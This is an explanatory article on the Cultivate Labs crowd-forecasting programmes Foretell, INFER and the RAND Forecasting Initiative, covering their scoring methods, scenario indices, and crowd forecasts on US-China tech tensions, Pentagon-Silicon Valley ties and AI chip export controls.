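# Crowd forecasts of AI and emerging technology on Cultivate Labs platforms

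## The platforms, their questions and how forecasts were scored

Cultivate Labs is a Chicago company that builds and runs websites for crowd forecasting. Many people each estimate how likely an event is, and software combines their estimates into a single probability or number, called the crowd forecast. According to *Adam Siegel*, the Belfer Center's biography of the co-founder and chief executive, the company was founded in 2014 and its clients include security agencies in the United States and Europe, drug companies and investment banks.

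From 2020 Cultivate Labs supplied one site to three American programmes in turn. Foretell, at Georgetown University, became INFER, at the University of Maryland, in 2022, and INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. Forecasters kept their accounts when Foretell became INFER. The questions dealt mainly with technology and security policy, including AI, computer chips and the rivalry between the United States and China, and expanded over time to geopolitics more generally.

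### Hosts, money and closure

Foretell began as a pilot project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown. Its first season opened on 24 February 2020, according to season records on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site. CSET Foretell's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), the launch post from that June, describes the project's single large question as what the "technology-security landscape" would look like in 2025. CSET's analysts and outside experts proposed the topics.

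Russell (2022) announced the move to Maryland on 31 January 2022 in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. More than 2,000 people had taken part by then. Adam Russell was chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a university laboratory funded by the Department of Defense. INFER stands for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. After the move, US government policymakers would define the questions.

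Philanthropy funded INFER. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $7,993,780 over two years to ARLIS for two forecasting platforms, and Good Ventures' record of the same grant, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*, dates the award to September 2021. It is unclear how far the work inside government got. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) described the public site as one of several, with others for people inside the government. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) described classified government sites as a future goal when it announced the next handover.

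RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, took over the programme in February 2024 and launched it under its new name that September. In a May 2025 brochure, RAND (2025) still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The programme had ended by 1 August 2026. Its site is now a read-only archive, and the closing notice of the RAND Forecasting Initiative there gives no date or reason. The programme had seven seasons, according to the archive. The first ran to March 2021, the second filled the rest of that year, and the next three each covered a calendar year. If that pattern held, the seventh season was 2026 and the programme closed partway through it.

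Other sites put technology questions to crowds in much the same way. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) confirms that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran on Cultivate's software. The British government's internal programme, Cosmic Bazaar, had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. In February 2023, INFER announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would post identical questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet to their own crowds and compare the answers (INFER, 2023).

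### From a question to a crowd forecast

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), RAND researchers and the policymakers they supported usually brought a broad issue to the programme's staff, who broke it down into individual questions for the site. An invented example is "Will the US government put new export restrictions on a certain chipmaker within the next 100 days?" Resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which answer was correct, appeared below each question. Often these just named an authoritative database, while others set out how staff would treat borderline cases. Forecasters could ask for a clarification, but staff had sole discretion over the final answer.

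Some questions offered more than two answers. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* describes an early INFER question on the price of a ton of aluminium, where just over half of 82 forecasts favoured the $3,000 to $3,500 range.

Forecasters entered a probability and wrote a short rationale with links to sources. Staff used these rationales in their reports to government to help explain why the crowd disagreed with an agency's internal forecast, or why forecasters disagreed with each other. Under a rule in place by September 2024, forecasters could use chatbots for research if they named the model, but moderators could remove text that a chatbot appeared to have written.

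The programme asked forecasters to return several times a month to update their forecasts, on the grounds that the most accurate forecasters update more than average. If someone forecast twice in a day, only the later entry counted towards the score. Forecasters could not withdraw from a question under INFER, but RAND's version let them withdraw and scored them only up to that day.

The software calculated the crowd forecast as the mean of individual forecasts. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* gives the example of three people who put the chance of a cancelled Olympics at 80, 65 and 90 per cent. Their crowd forecast is about 78 per cent, and it changes whenever one of them revises their forecast.

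A plain mean gives a newcomer's guess the same weight as the best forecaster's. In its August 2022 FAQ, INFER planned to switch over time to methods that put more weight on people with good track records. Two years later, the RAND Forecasting Initiative repeated the plan word for word in its own FAQ, still in the future tense. This is a bit odd, because ARLIS itself cites research for the US intelligence community in which combining forecasts better, using factors such as past performance, raised accuracy by as much as 30 per cent. Judging by these FAQs, the operators used a cruder method for the public crowd forecast for years, though they knew how to build a better one.

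### The Brier score and the relative Brier score

Once the answer was known, an administrator resolved the question and the software scored everyone who had forecast on it. The basic measure was the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. It is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities given and what happened, counting 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others:

Brier score = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … 

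Here each f is the probability on one answer and each o is 1 or 0. If the government restricts the chipmaker, the forecaster who put 70 per cent on "yes", and therefore 30 per cent on "no", scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it does not, the same forecast scores 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Answering 50 per cent to a yes/no question always scores 0.5, which is a useful benchmark. It does not apply to questions with more answers, since an even split across four options scores 0.75.

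Brier scores published elsewhere may not be directly comparable with these figures. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes another common version, which uses only the probability of "yes" and runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the forecast that scored 0.18 above would score 0.09.

A raw Brier score also depends heavily on how hard the question was. The leaderboards therefore used the relative Brier score, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative describes as a measure of accuracy compared with the crowd. (Older documents call it the accuracy score or net Brier points.) Schuler and colleagues, who had run tournaments on Cultivate's software, explained that the calculation starts with the forecaster's Brier score minus the median score of everyone forecasting that day, for each day the forecaster has a live forecast. The relative score is the sum of these differences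 divided by the number of days the question was open. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the typical forecaster.

In the chipmaker example, the forecaster says 70 per cent for the first 50 days and 90 per cent for the last 50. The daily scores are 0.18 and then 0.02, an average of 0.10. If the median score is 0.32 throughout, which is the score for a forecast of 60 per cent, the relative score is 0.10 − 0.32 = −0.22. The method rewards people for being right early. A second person who joins on day 51 and says 90 per cent has a better Brier score, 0.02, but a worse relative score, −0.15, because their lead of 0.30 over the median applies to only half of the question's 100 days.

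Schuler and colleagues complained that the scoring rule penalises early mistakes more heavily than late ones. In their example, two people give 25 per cent to something that then happens, one on both days of a two-day question and the other only on the last day. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.25, so the early forecaster comes out worse despite having had less information. Days without a forecast count as zero, the same as matching the median, so a forecaster who is unsure of beating the others has a reason to wait. The replacement proposed by Schuler and colleagues assigns the maximum error of 2 to every day without a forecast and weights errors more heavily as the outcome approaches. One can defend the original rule, since a bad forecast that stands for longer also misleads readers of the crowd forecast for longer. But a programme that wants early warning should worry about a rule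 that discourages early forecasts.

The relative score compares a forecaster with the median forecaster, not with the crowd forecast. Because the Brier score squares errors, the score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, and it is usually better. A forecaster with a clearly negative relative score, which means better than the median, can still be less accurate than the crowd forecast that policymakers received.

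### Who the forecasters were

Anyone interested could apply, and the programmes required no background in the subjects. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative gives these closing totals:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3,433 |
| Forecasts submitted | 200,901 |
| Rationales written | 183,752 |
| Questions published | 409 |
| Questions scored | 298 |

That is about 59 forecasts per person, but far fewer people took part in any one year than the total suggests. Season records on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site rank 152 people in the first season, 397 in 2021, 450 in 2022 and 375 in 2023. Another 111 questions never received a score. The archive does not break these down by reason, but closing a platform leaves its open questions unscored, and those with distant end dates are the most likely to still be open.

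Paid "pro forecasters", mostly people with good past scores, did much of the forecasting. Foretell chose the first 50 from people who had taken part extensively in its first season and scored highly on at least ten resolved questions, and it reserved a few places for high-ranking users of other forecasting sites (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*). INFER doubled the group to 100 in 2022 and chose 85 in 2023, and RAND had 50 in 2024. Pay was $200 a month for eight to ten hours of work. Past accuracy was never the only criterion. INFER's *2023 Pro Forecaster selections begin in December* (2022) adds research, regular updating and thoughtful commentary, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* opened a few places to subject experts with no forecasting record.

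The 2023 Pro Forecasters included current and former State Department staff, graduate students, scientists and political consultants, and half lived outside the United States, according to INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023). In *Forecasting Like a Pro*, RAND interviewed a later pro, Lennart Heim, who researched the computing power behind advanced AI. The "crowd" and the "experts" therefore overlapped more than those labels suggest.

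The programmes always reported that the pros were better forecasters. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) says that the pros supplied 45 per cent of Foretell's 2021 forecasts and beat the wider crowd, with some of the largest margins on Chinese technology and on technology in international relations. That comparison may be partly circular, because one of the post's two example questions had a deadline of July 2020, months before the pro scheme existed, and Foretell had chosen its pros for doing well in that season. For 2022, INFER reported a team relative Brier score of −1.04 for the pros, totalled across the season's questions, which was the second best of any team. The same post reports that three of the ten most accurate individuals were pros.

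The 2024 result looks cleaner because it follows the pros through a new season. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) charts the pro team's cumulative relative Brier score falling as questions resolved, and reports that the pros consistently beat the crowd. People with good records who were paid to keep their forecasts up to date probably did better than the typical participant. But if the score still worked as Schuler and colleagues described it, the chart does not show whether the pros beat the crowd forecast itself. All of these comparisons also come from the organisations that ran the scheme.

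### The dispute

These scoring methods don't work for the questions policymakers most wanted answered. Nobody can give a Brier score to "who will lead in AI?", and a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until then. The programmes therefore asked many short questions with checkable answers, such as trade figures or export rules over the next three to 18 months, and treated the results as indicators of the larger outcome. Critics doubt that combining these answers can settle the larger question, and would rather rely on panels of experts or on models that extrapolate from historical comparisons. INFER's own researchers regarded how far ahead a crowd can usefully forecast as an open question.

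## Using short-term forecasts to inform large policy questions

Foretell took its approach to large questions from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2010 to 2014. The project's crowds were good at forecasting well-defined events between a month and a year away.

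Tetlock proposed addressing large questions with clusters of small, checkable ones, an approach the programmes later used. Suppose two experts disagree about whether the United States and China are heading for a cold war. They probably also expect different things from trade, visas and military incidents over the next year. No single result would prove either expert right, but a cluster of results could make one view more plausible. Forecasting these results would also make the debate more honest. Tetlock (2014) argued in *Forecasting Tournaments* that people can hide bad forecasts behind rhetoric in ordinary debate, but that doing so is harder in a tournament that demands clear claims.

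In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining forecasts with scenario planning, where planners imagine several different futures. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives an example from the pandemic, with one scenario in which life returned to normal quickly and another with years of disruption. Forecasters could estimate the chance of distributing an effective vaccine by the next spring, and if they thought it was low, governments should plan for the longer disruption.

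### From three scenarios to an index

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a simplified version of this on Foretell, which then had about 1,000 registered forecasters. They started with three scenarios for 2025:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** US-China tensions rise and the AI industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall, the AI industry booms and technology companies hire remotely around the world.
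- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise, the economy deteriorates and the AI industry relies more on defence money.

They left out a fourth scenario, with falling tensions and a declining AI industry, because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely. A policy that works in all three remaining scenarios is expensive, so evidence that one is becoming more likely would let officials spend less on preparing for the other two.

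The next step was to list predictors, meaning the trends one would expect to see on the way to each scenario, and then metrics for each predictor. For every metric, the authors calculated a historical projection, using a standard formula that extends past trends and gives recent data more weight. They also gave the crowd the historical data and asked for a forecast. The trend departure is the gap between the two, divided by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval:

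Trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) / width of the interval

For US-China goods trade in 2021, the crowd forecast was $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the full width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a trend departure of 0.9 toward lower trade. Dividing by the width puts steady and volatile metrics on the same scale. A value at the edge of a symmetrical interval scores 0.5, so 0.9 is well outside it.

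Lower trade was one of four metrics for rising US-China tensions. Another was the share of O visas (for people with extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals.

| Metric | Trend departure towards tension | Equal weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower US-China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas for Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| More unfavourable US opinion of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
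| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Tension index** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

The simple average is (0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.6. Page and colleagues also gave an example of a weighted average, with trade counting most and the airspace incursions least, which is 0.45 + 0.22 + 0.10 + 0, or about 0.8.

They concluded from the results as a whole that the two high-tension scenarios were closely matched. They did not average the predictors into a score for each scenario because they thought that, with so few metrics, averaging would magnify errors without adding insight.

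Averaging the predictors, which the authors declined to do, would have given a very different answer. The largest trend departure by far, 5.2, was for software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, and growth in remote work was a predictor of Virtually Integrated. If each predictor counts equally, and counts as negative when it points away from a scenario, Virtually Integrated, the one scenario the authors thought was losing, scores about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized. The authors were sensible not to let a pandemic jump in remote work determine the result, but their main conclusion therefore depended on their own judgement about which predictors mattered, and not just on the crowd.

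### Testing the crowd against the trend

In March 2021, CSET checked the first 16 metrics with known results. For example, the historical projection for US-China trade in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, a trend departure of (510 − 635) / 151, or −0.8. (The sign here follows the metric, so lower trade is negative.) Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd expected too large a fall, but its error of 0.3 was smaller than the projection's 0.5.

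Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was closer on nine metrics and the projection on two, and CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors were nearly equal. The remote work metric accounts for about a third of the crowd's advantage, but without it the mean errors are still roughly 0.3 and 0.5.

The forecasters did beat the trend projection, but 2020 made this much easier because they knew about the pandemic, while the formula used only past data. Five of the 16 outcomes fell clearly outside the projection's 95 per cent interval, compared with an expected number of about one. The test suggests that people can improve on a mechanical projection when something unusual is happening. It did not compare the crowd with experts, who also knew about the pandemic.

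Some of the crowd's misses were about facial recognition. The crowd expected funding for facial recognition companies and negative coverage of the technology to stay close to their historical trends, but both fell well below them. CSET thought such errors were useful because they showed where conventional wisdom was wrong.

CSET also warned that the sample was small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. More seriously, some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. CSET recalculated the crowd forecast at an earlier date for the questions most at risk and found no material difference in any of them. It promised to close future questions before the forecast period began.

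The 2021 trade question behind the tension index came much closer to that standard. It closed on 1 March 2021, and the crowd did badly. The archived page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020), shows a final crowd forecast of 9 per cent for the correct answer, trade above $640 billion. The crowd's Brier score was about 1.14, worse than the 0.80 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the five answers. The historical projection of about $647 billion was in the correct range.

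Replacing the crowd's trade forecast with the actual outcome, and leaving the other three metrics unchanged, lowers the tension index from 0.6 to about 0.4. Under the alternative weights, it falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Putting extra weight on trade, the metric that seemed most important, made the index more sensitive to an error in that forecast.

### Which 2025 arrived

The Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario came closest to what happened, as US-China trade fell while the AI industry boomed. Goods trade between the two countries was down to $414.7 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026), and US exports to China fell by about a quarter that year alone. The US-China Business Council attributes the fall in exports to unprecedented tariffs and Chinese retaliation.

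The authors deserve some credit, because they ruled out the low-tension world and the crowd's forecasts leaned slightly towards growth in commercial AI investment. But the trend departure of 0.2 was well within normal variation and did not indicate how large the boom would be. In 2020, two years into a trade war, many people also expected tension to rise. The trade forecast behind the index was wrong for the year it covered, even though trade did collapse four years later. A correct conclusion about 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the index worked.

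One part of the winning scenario fits less well. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described growing friction between the defence and technology sectors, with companies resisting security restrictions more and more boldly. Foretell's next large study was about that relationship.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

*Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) began with a survey of 17 "stakeholders" with a professional interest in relations between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. They included people from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, as well as former defence officials. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change, and two expected it to get worse.

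Interviews produced two measures of the relationship, contracts and the Pentagon's access to technical talent, and six factors that might affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and employee protests. Page turned these into 19 metrics. The stakeholders forecast each metric once, and 382 Foretell users made more than 2,700 forecasts on the same metrics. The crowd was meant to be a neutral third party whose forecasts could help settle disagreements that arose because optimists and pessimists expected different numbers.

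The two cohorts' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics, and each time the crowd was closer to the less hopeful cohort:

| Metric | "Improve" cohort | "Same/worse" cohort | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
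| Annual Pentagon contracts with those companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Statistical significance doesn't mean much here. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 19 comparisons between two groups that don't differ would produce about one significant result by luck. Three or more would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the metrics were independent, but they aren't, because someone optimistic about technology companies' revenue may well be optimistic about their contracts too. With cohorts of ten and seven, a single unusual answer can also shift an average noticeably. The significance tests also only address whether the cohorts disagreed, not whether the crowd was right.

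The crowd was more optimistic than the stakeholders on some questions. It gave a 25 per cent chance that employees at a big technology company would protest against military work within a year, while the stakeholders gave 46 per cent. It also expected more of the prototypes sponsored by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, to lead to large purchases. Some of the gaps came from timing. New figures on technology funding, published after the stakeholders had answered, probably raised the crowd's forecasts.

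The three headline metrics had mixed fates:

- **Confidence in the military** fell further than the crowd or either cohort expected. Younis, in *Confidence in U.S. Military Lowest in Over Two Decades*, reports that only 60 per cent of Americans had high confidence in Gallup's June 2023 poll.
- **Revenue** came in below all three forecasts. The five companies' quarterly results add up to about $1.7 trillion for the year to June 2024, so the crowd was closer than the optimists but still about a third too high.
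- **Contracts** never got an official answer. The archived page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021), shows that an administrator voided the question after losing access to the data.

The contracts metric counted only money formally committed in public records, which came to $878 million in the year to March 2021. Gonzalez cites an estimate that military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022, and thinks the true figure is probably much higher. The estimate covers more agencies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the metric missed much of the business it was supposed to track.

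Page's survey defined an improved relationship as one with more exchange of information, technology and talent. By late 2024 the optimists looked right. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that leading AI developers were seeking or deepening ties with the military, and that some had loosened their own restrictions on defence work. But the Pentagon later broke with one of these developers, Anthropic, and designated it a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

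So the answer in 2026 depends on the company. Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks government technology contracts, had already argued that companies took different positions on military work and that there was no general divide. If so, "the relationship" was a poor thing to forecast.

The study also shows how a good forecast can mislead. Most stakeholders thought that growing distrust of the military or government would damage the relationship. Confidence in the military then fell by more than the crowd expected, but AI companies still moved closer to the Pentagon. An official who relied on the crowd's forecast of that metric and the stakeholders' view of its effect would have drawn the wrong conclusion about 2024. The revenue forecast had a different problem, because stakeholders disagreed about whether a stronger technology sector would help or harm the relationship, and forecasting revenue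 can't settle that disagreement.

### Objections to the method

One objection is that whoever picks the metrics and weights largely determines the result. Page and colleagues published their data and model so that others could try alternatives, and argued that large departures should hold up under most technical choices. That is a fair defence of the projection formula, but it is much less convincing for the choice of metrics, because the largest departure pointed to the wrong scenario.

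Page's 2021 study improved on this by building the metrics from interviews with stakeholders. But several stakeholders named important factors that were hard to measure, including AI regulation and the Pentagon's culture, so Page recommended using the forecasts alongside scenario planning. For example, Foretell had questions about employee protests and lethal autonomous drones, but none of the 19 metrics covered a dispute between a company and the Pentagon over terms of use, like Anthropic's.

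Forecasters might also lie to push a policy they favour. Page and colleagues accepted that their method depends on forecasters acting in good faith, but thought the risk was best handled in concrete cases and too small to outweigh the benefits. The risk seems more worrying for questions with few forecasters. Only 69 people forecast 2021 trade with China, and a few determined users can shift a simple average of so few people's forecasts. Lying would hurt their accuracy rankings, but someone who cared more about the policy might accept that.

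The authors' more modest claims hold up better. They said that breaking a question down would help analysts see where they disagree, and Page's study did separate disputes about what will happen from disputes about what it would mean. They also wanted a written record of expectations so that people would notice surprises. The new funding figures in 2021 were well above any stakeholder's forecast, which might have gone unnoticed without such a record.

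### Did officials use the forecasts?

The programmes' own accounts describe plenty of contact with government. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022) describes how the team worked with parts of the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence community to break strategic issues into questions. The team also sent quarterly reports on topics such as AI and microelectronics, and alerts when a crowd forecast shifted sharply, for example on protests in Russia. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) also describes workshops with intelligence and defence experts on Iran's nuclear capabilities, and reports that used a language model to summarise forecasters' reasons.

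After the move to RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative collected forecasts for RAND researchers, including a team studying Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections. It also supplied forecasts on security hotspots to a government body it did not name. The stated purpose was to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events.

None of these three annual reviews identifies a decision that an official made or changed because of a crowd forecast. Such decisions may exist, and some would be secret. The public evidence shows that officials helped write questions and received reports, but not that the forecasts influenced policy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's closing notice makes the fairly modest claim that the forecasts informed RAND research and policy analysis.

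Supporters of crowd forecasting outside the programmes acknowledged that it was hard to get intelligence agencies to use it. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that earlier attempts to establish it in US intelligence had failed for bureaucratic reasons, though it saw Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as proof that change was possible. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024) largely blamed internal politics for the failure to get probability estimates into intelligence analysis. They wanted forecasts included in regular intelligence briefings, a simple way for policymakers to request them, and a review of how the forecasts affected decisions. They suggested the RAND programme as one possible host for a new pilot.

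By May 2026, INFER and its successor had been working with government for almost three years. That month, the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) was still arguing that intelligence analysts should add forecasting to their existing methods.

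## What the crowds predicted about AI, computing power and chip export controls

The crowds were usually right about whether the US government would pass a law or impose a control by a given date. They were much worse at predicting how much chip trade there would be a year later. Their successes are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the archive highlights the last forecast before each question closed, when the answer was often nearly obvious, and because narrow resolution criteria excluded much of what the government did.

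### Chip controls and trade, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 the Trump administration was considering putting SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list. Foretell gave its users a month to estimate the chance of a listing by 14 October. Their final forecast was 18 per cent, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), and the administration had not listed SMIC by the deadline.

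SMIC still came under new controls that September, within weeks of the 18 per cent forecast, when the Commerce Department told the chip industry that its rules on military end users applied to the company. The question counted only the Entity List, and the department did not add SMIC to that list until December. The forecast therefore covered only part of SMIC's risk of facing new controls.

Foretell worded its next question better. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) covered five other companies and counted both kinds of control. The crowd gave a 64 per cent chance that none of them would face new controls in 2021, and none did.

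That question was one of several used in a set of scenarios by Michael Page and Saif Khan, who studied semiconductor supply chains at CSET. In their December 2020 post for CSET Foretell, they treat the industry's future as depending on China's access to both foreign chips and the foreign equipment used to make chips.

| | China can buy foreign equipment | The US and its allies restrict equipment |
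|---|---|---|
| **China can buy foreign chips** | I. China imports chips while building up its own industry, and the US slowly loses leverage | II. China's new factories stall, so it stays dependent on imported chips and the US keeps its leverage |
| **The US and its allies restrict chips** | III. China subsidises its chipmakers, which buy more equipment and make more chips, many of them older types | IV. China loses access to advanced chips, and the global supply chain splits in two |

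The scenarios suggest that controls on chips alone could backfire by pushing China to build factories with imported equipment. Khan and Page proposed seven metrics for tracking which scenario was becoming more likely, including trade values, changes in export policy and the share of equipment makers' revenue from China. The table shows the crowd's results on these metrics and on a later question about Chinese chip output, with Brier scores calculated from the final crowd forecasts.

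| Question | Open to forecasts | Forecasters | Final forecast for the answer that occurred | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC on the Entity List by 14 October 2020 | Sep–Oct 2020 | 85 | 82% (no) | 0.06 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers under new controls in 2021 | Dec 2020–Apr 2021 | 88 | 64% (none) | 0.20 |
| China's share of top equipment makers' revenue, 2021 | Dec 2020–Apr 2021 | 63 | 44% (25–30%) | 0.43 |
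| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | Nov 2020–Mar 2021 | 62 | 11% (over $5.7bn) | 1.02 |
| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, 2021 | Nov 2020–Mar 2021 | 59 | 13% ($40–50bn) | 1.05 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | Apr 2021–Jan 2023 | 70 | 36% (over $410bn) | 0.61 |
| Chinese chip output, 2022 | Feb 2022–Jan 2023 | 70 | 91% (300–400bn units) | 0.01 |

The revenue question concerned Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML, the five largest equipment makers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) lists five possible ranges, to which the crowd gave 4, 14, 44, 29 and 8 per cent. The third was correct, so the score is:

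0.04² + 0.14² + (0.44 − 1)² + 0.29² + 0.08² ≈ 0.43

A forecast giving equal odds to all five ranges would have scored 0.80, so this forecast was useful. It closed in April 2021, with most of the year still ahead.

The two trade forecasts that closed in March 2021 were less accurate than equal odds on every answer would have been. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020), the crowd put 89 per cent on values below the actual figure. It put 82 per cent on values that were too low in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), which covered equipment. The crowd had also underestimated total US-China trade for 2021. Because these errors are all in the same direction, combining the questions doesn't cancel them out. A cluster of trade questions can therefore be closer to one piece of evidence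 than to several independent ones.

Chinese chip imports in 2022 were easier to predict because forecasting stayed open until the year was over. The crowd still slightly favoured the range below the correct one, by 40 per cent to 36, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive. An administrator voided a companion metric, US equipment exports in the first half of 2021, because of a data error and reissued it for 2022, according to a notice on the initiative's site.

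The 2021 results fit scenario I, with high trade and no new controls on the five chipmakers. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, which is the policy behind scenario IV. Chinese chip imports for 2022 were still in the highest forecast range. The metric covered integrated circuits of every kind, so it could stay high while China lost access to the most advanced ones. Even a perfect forecast of it would have been little help in identifying which scenario was developing.

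### New AI export controls in 2025

In January 2025 the United States introduced worldwide licence requirements for advanced AI chips and its first controls on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. The RAND Forecasting Initiative then asked whether the country would introduce new or expanded controls on AI chips, cloud access to computing power or model weights in 2025. The final crowd forecast in *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* was 5 per cent, and the question resolved "no".

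The crowd had thought "yes" slightly more likely than not for much of the year, so its record on this question is weaker than that forecast suggests. Earlier figures survive in snapshots of individual users' forecasting pages, such as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which show how far the crowd forecast had moved since the user's last forecast.

| Date in 2025 | Crowd forecast of "yes" | Brier score of that forecast | Forecast if only time had passed |
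|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 55% | 0.61 | 55% |
| 31 July | 56% | 0.63 | 40% |
| 5 December | 10% | 0.02 | 8% |
| 18 December | 9% | 0.02 | 4% |
| Close | 5% | 0.005 | 0% |

The last column assumes that 55 per cent was right on 9 May and that a new control was equally likely to arrive on any day until the end of December. The chance of a new control by the end of the year then falls with each day that passes without one. By 5 December this calculation gives 8 per cent, close to the crowd's 10. So the low forecasts in December don't show much insight into American policy, because someone who had learned nothing since May except that no qualifying control had appeared would have given roughly the same forecast.

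If the crowd forecast moved in a straight line between the known dates, its average daily Brier score from 9 May was about 0.35, or 70 times the score of the final forecast. The 55 per cent forecast may have been reasonable, since events with that probability fail to happen almost half the time, and one question can't show whether the crowd was overconfident. But a company or official planning for the rest of 2025 needed the forecast in May, and the archive's results table gives only the one from the end of December. The programmes' leaderboards were a better measure here because they scored forecasters on every day of a question.

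The government was also busy with chip controls during the period, although nothing it did in these cases counted:

- **It removed the January chip rule**, known as the diffusion rule. This loosened controls, and the question required new or expanded ones.
- **It restricted sales of chip-design software to China**, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2025). Software of this kind was not one of the three categories, and the measure applied to one country.
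- **It reversed itself on Nvidia's H20**, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The introduction to Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025), in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*, dates the ban to April, before the period began. By August the government was allowing sales with a 15 per cent export fee, which again loosened controls.

The resolution criteria required controls that applied broadly, not just to a single country or company, and took effect between 1 May and 31 December. The question's title gave the period only as "in 2025". Read literally, the answer was already "yes" before the first forecast, because the January rule and the April ban both fell in that year. The criteria also excluded the most likely kind of control, measures aimed at one country, given how much of American chip policy is about China.

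In a similar case in 2023, Good Judgment Open users estimated whether new US restrictions would stop Nvidia from selling the A800, another chip made for the Chinese market, to China without a licence before 10 November. According to Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023), the 51 forecasters gave a final probability of 10 per cent and the question closed "no". Restrictions counted only once a published rule took effect. The Commerce Department announced a rule covering the A800 on 17 October, but it did not take effect until 17 November.

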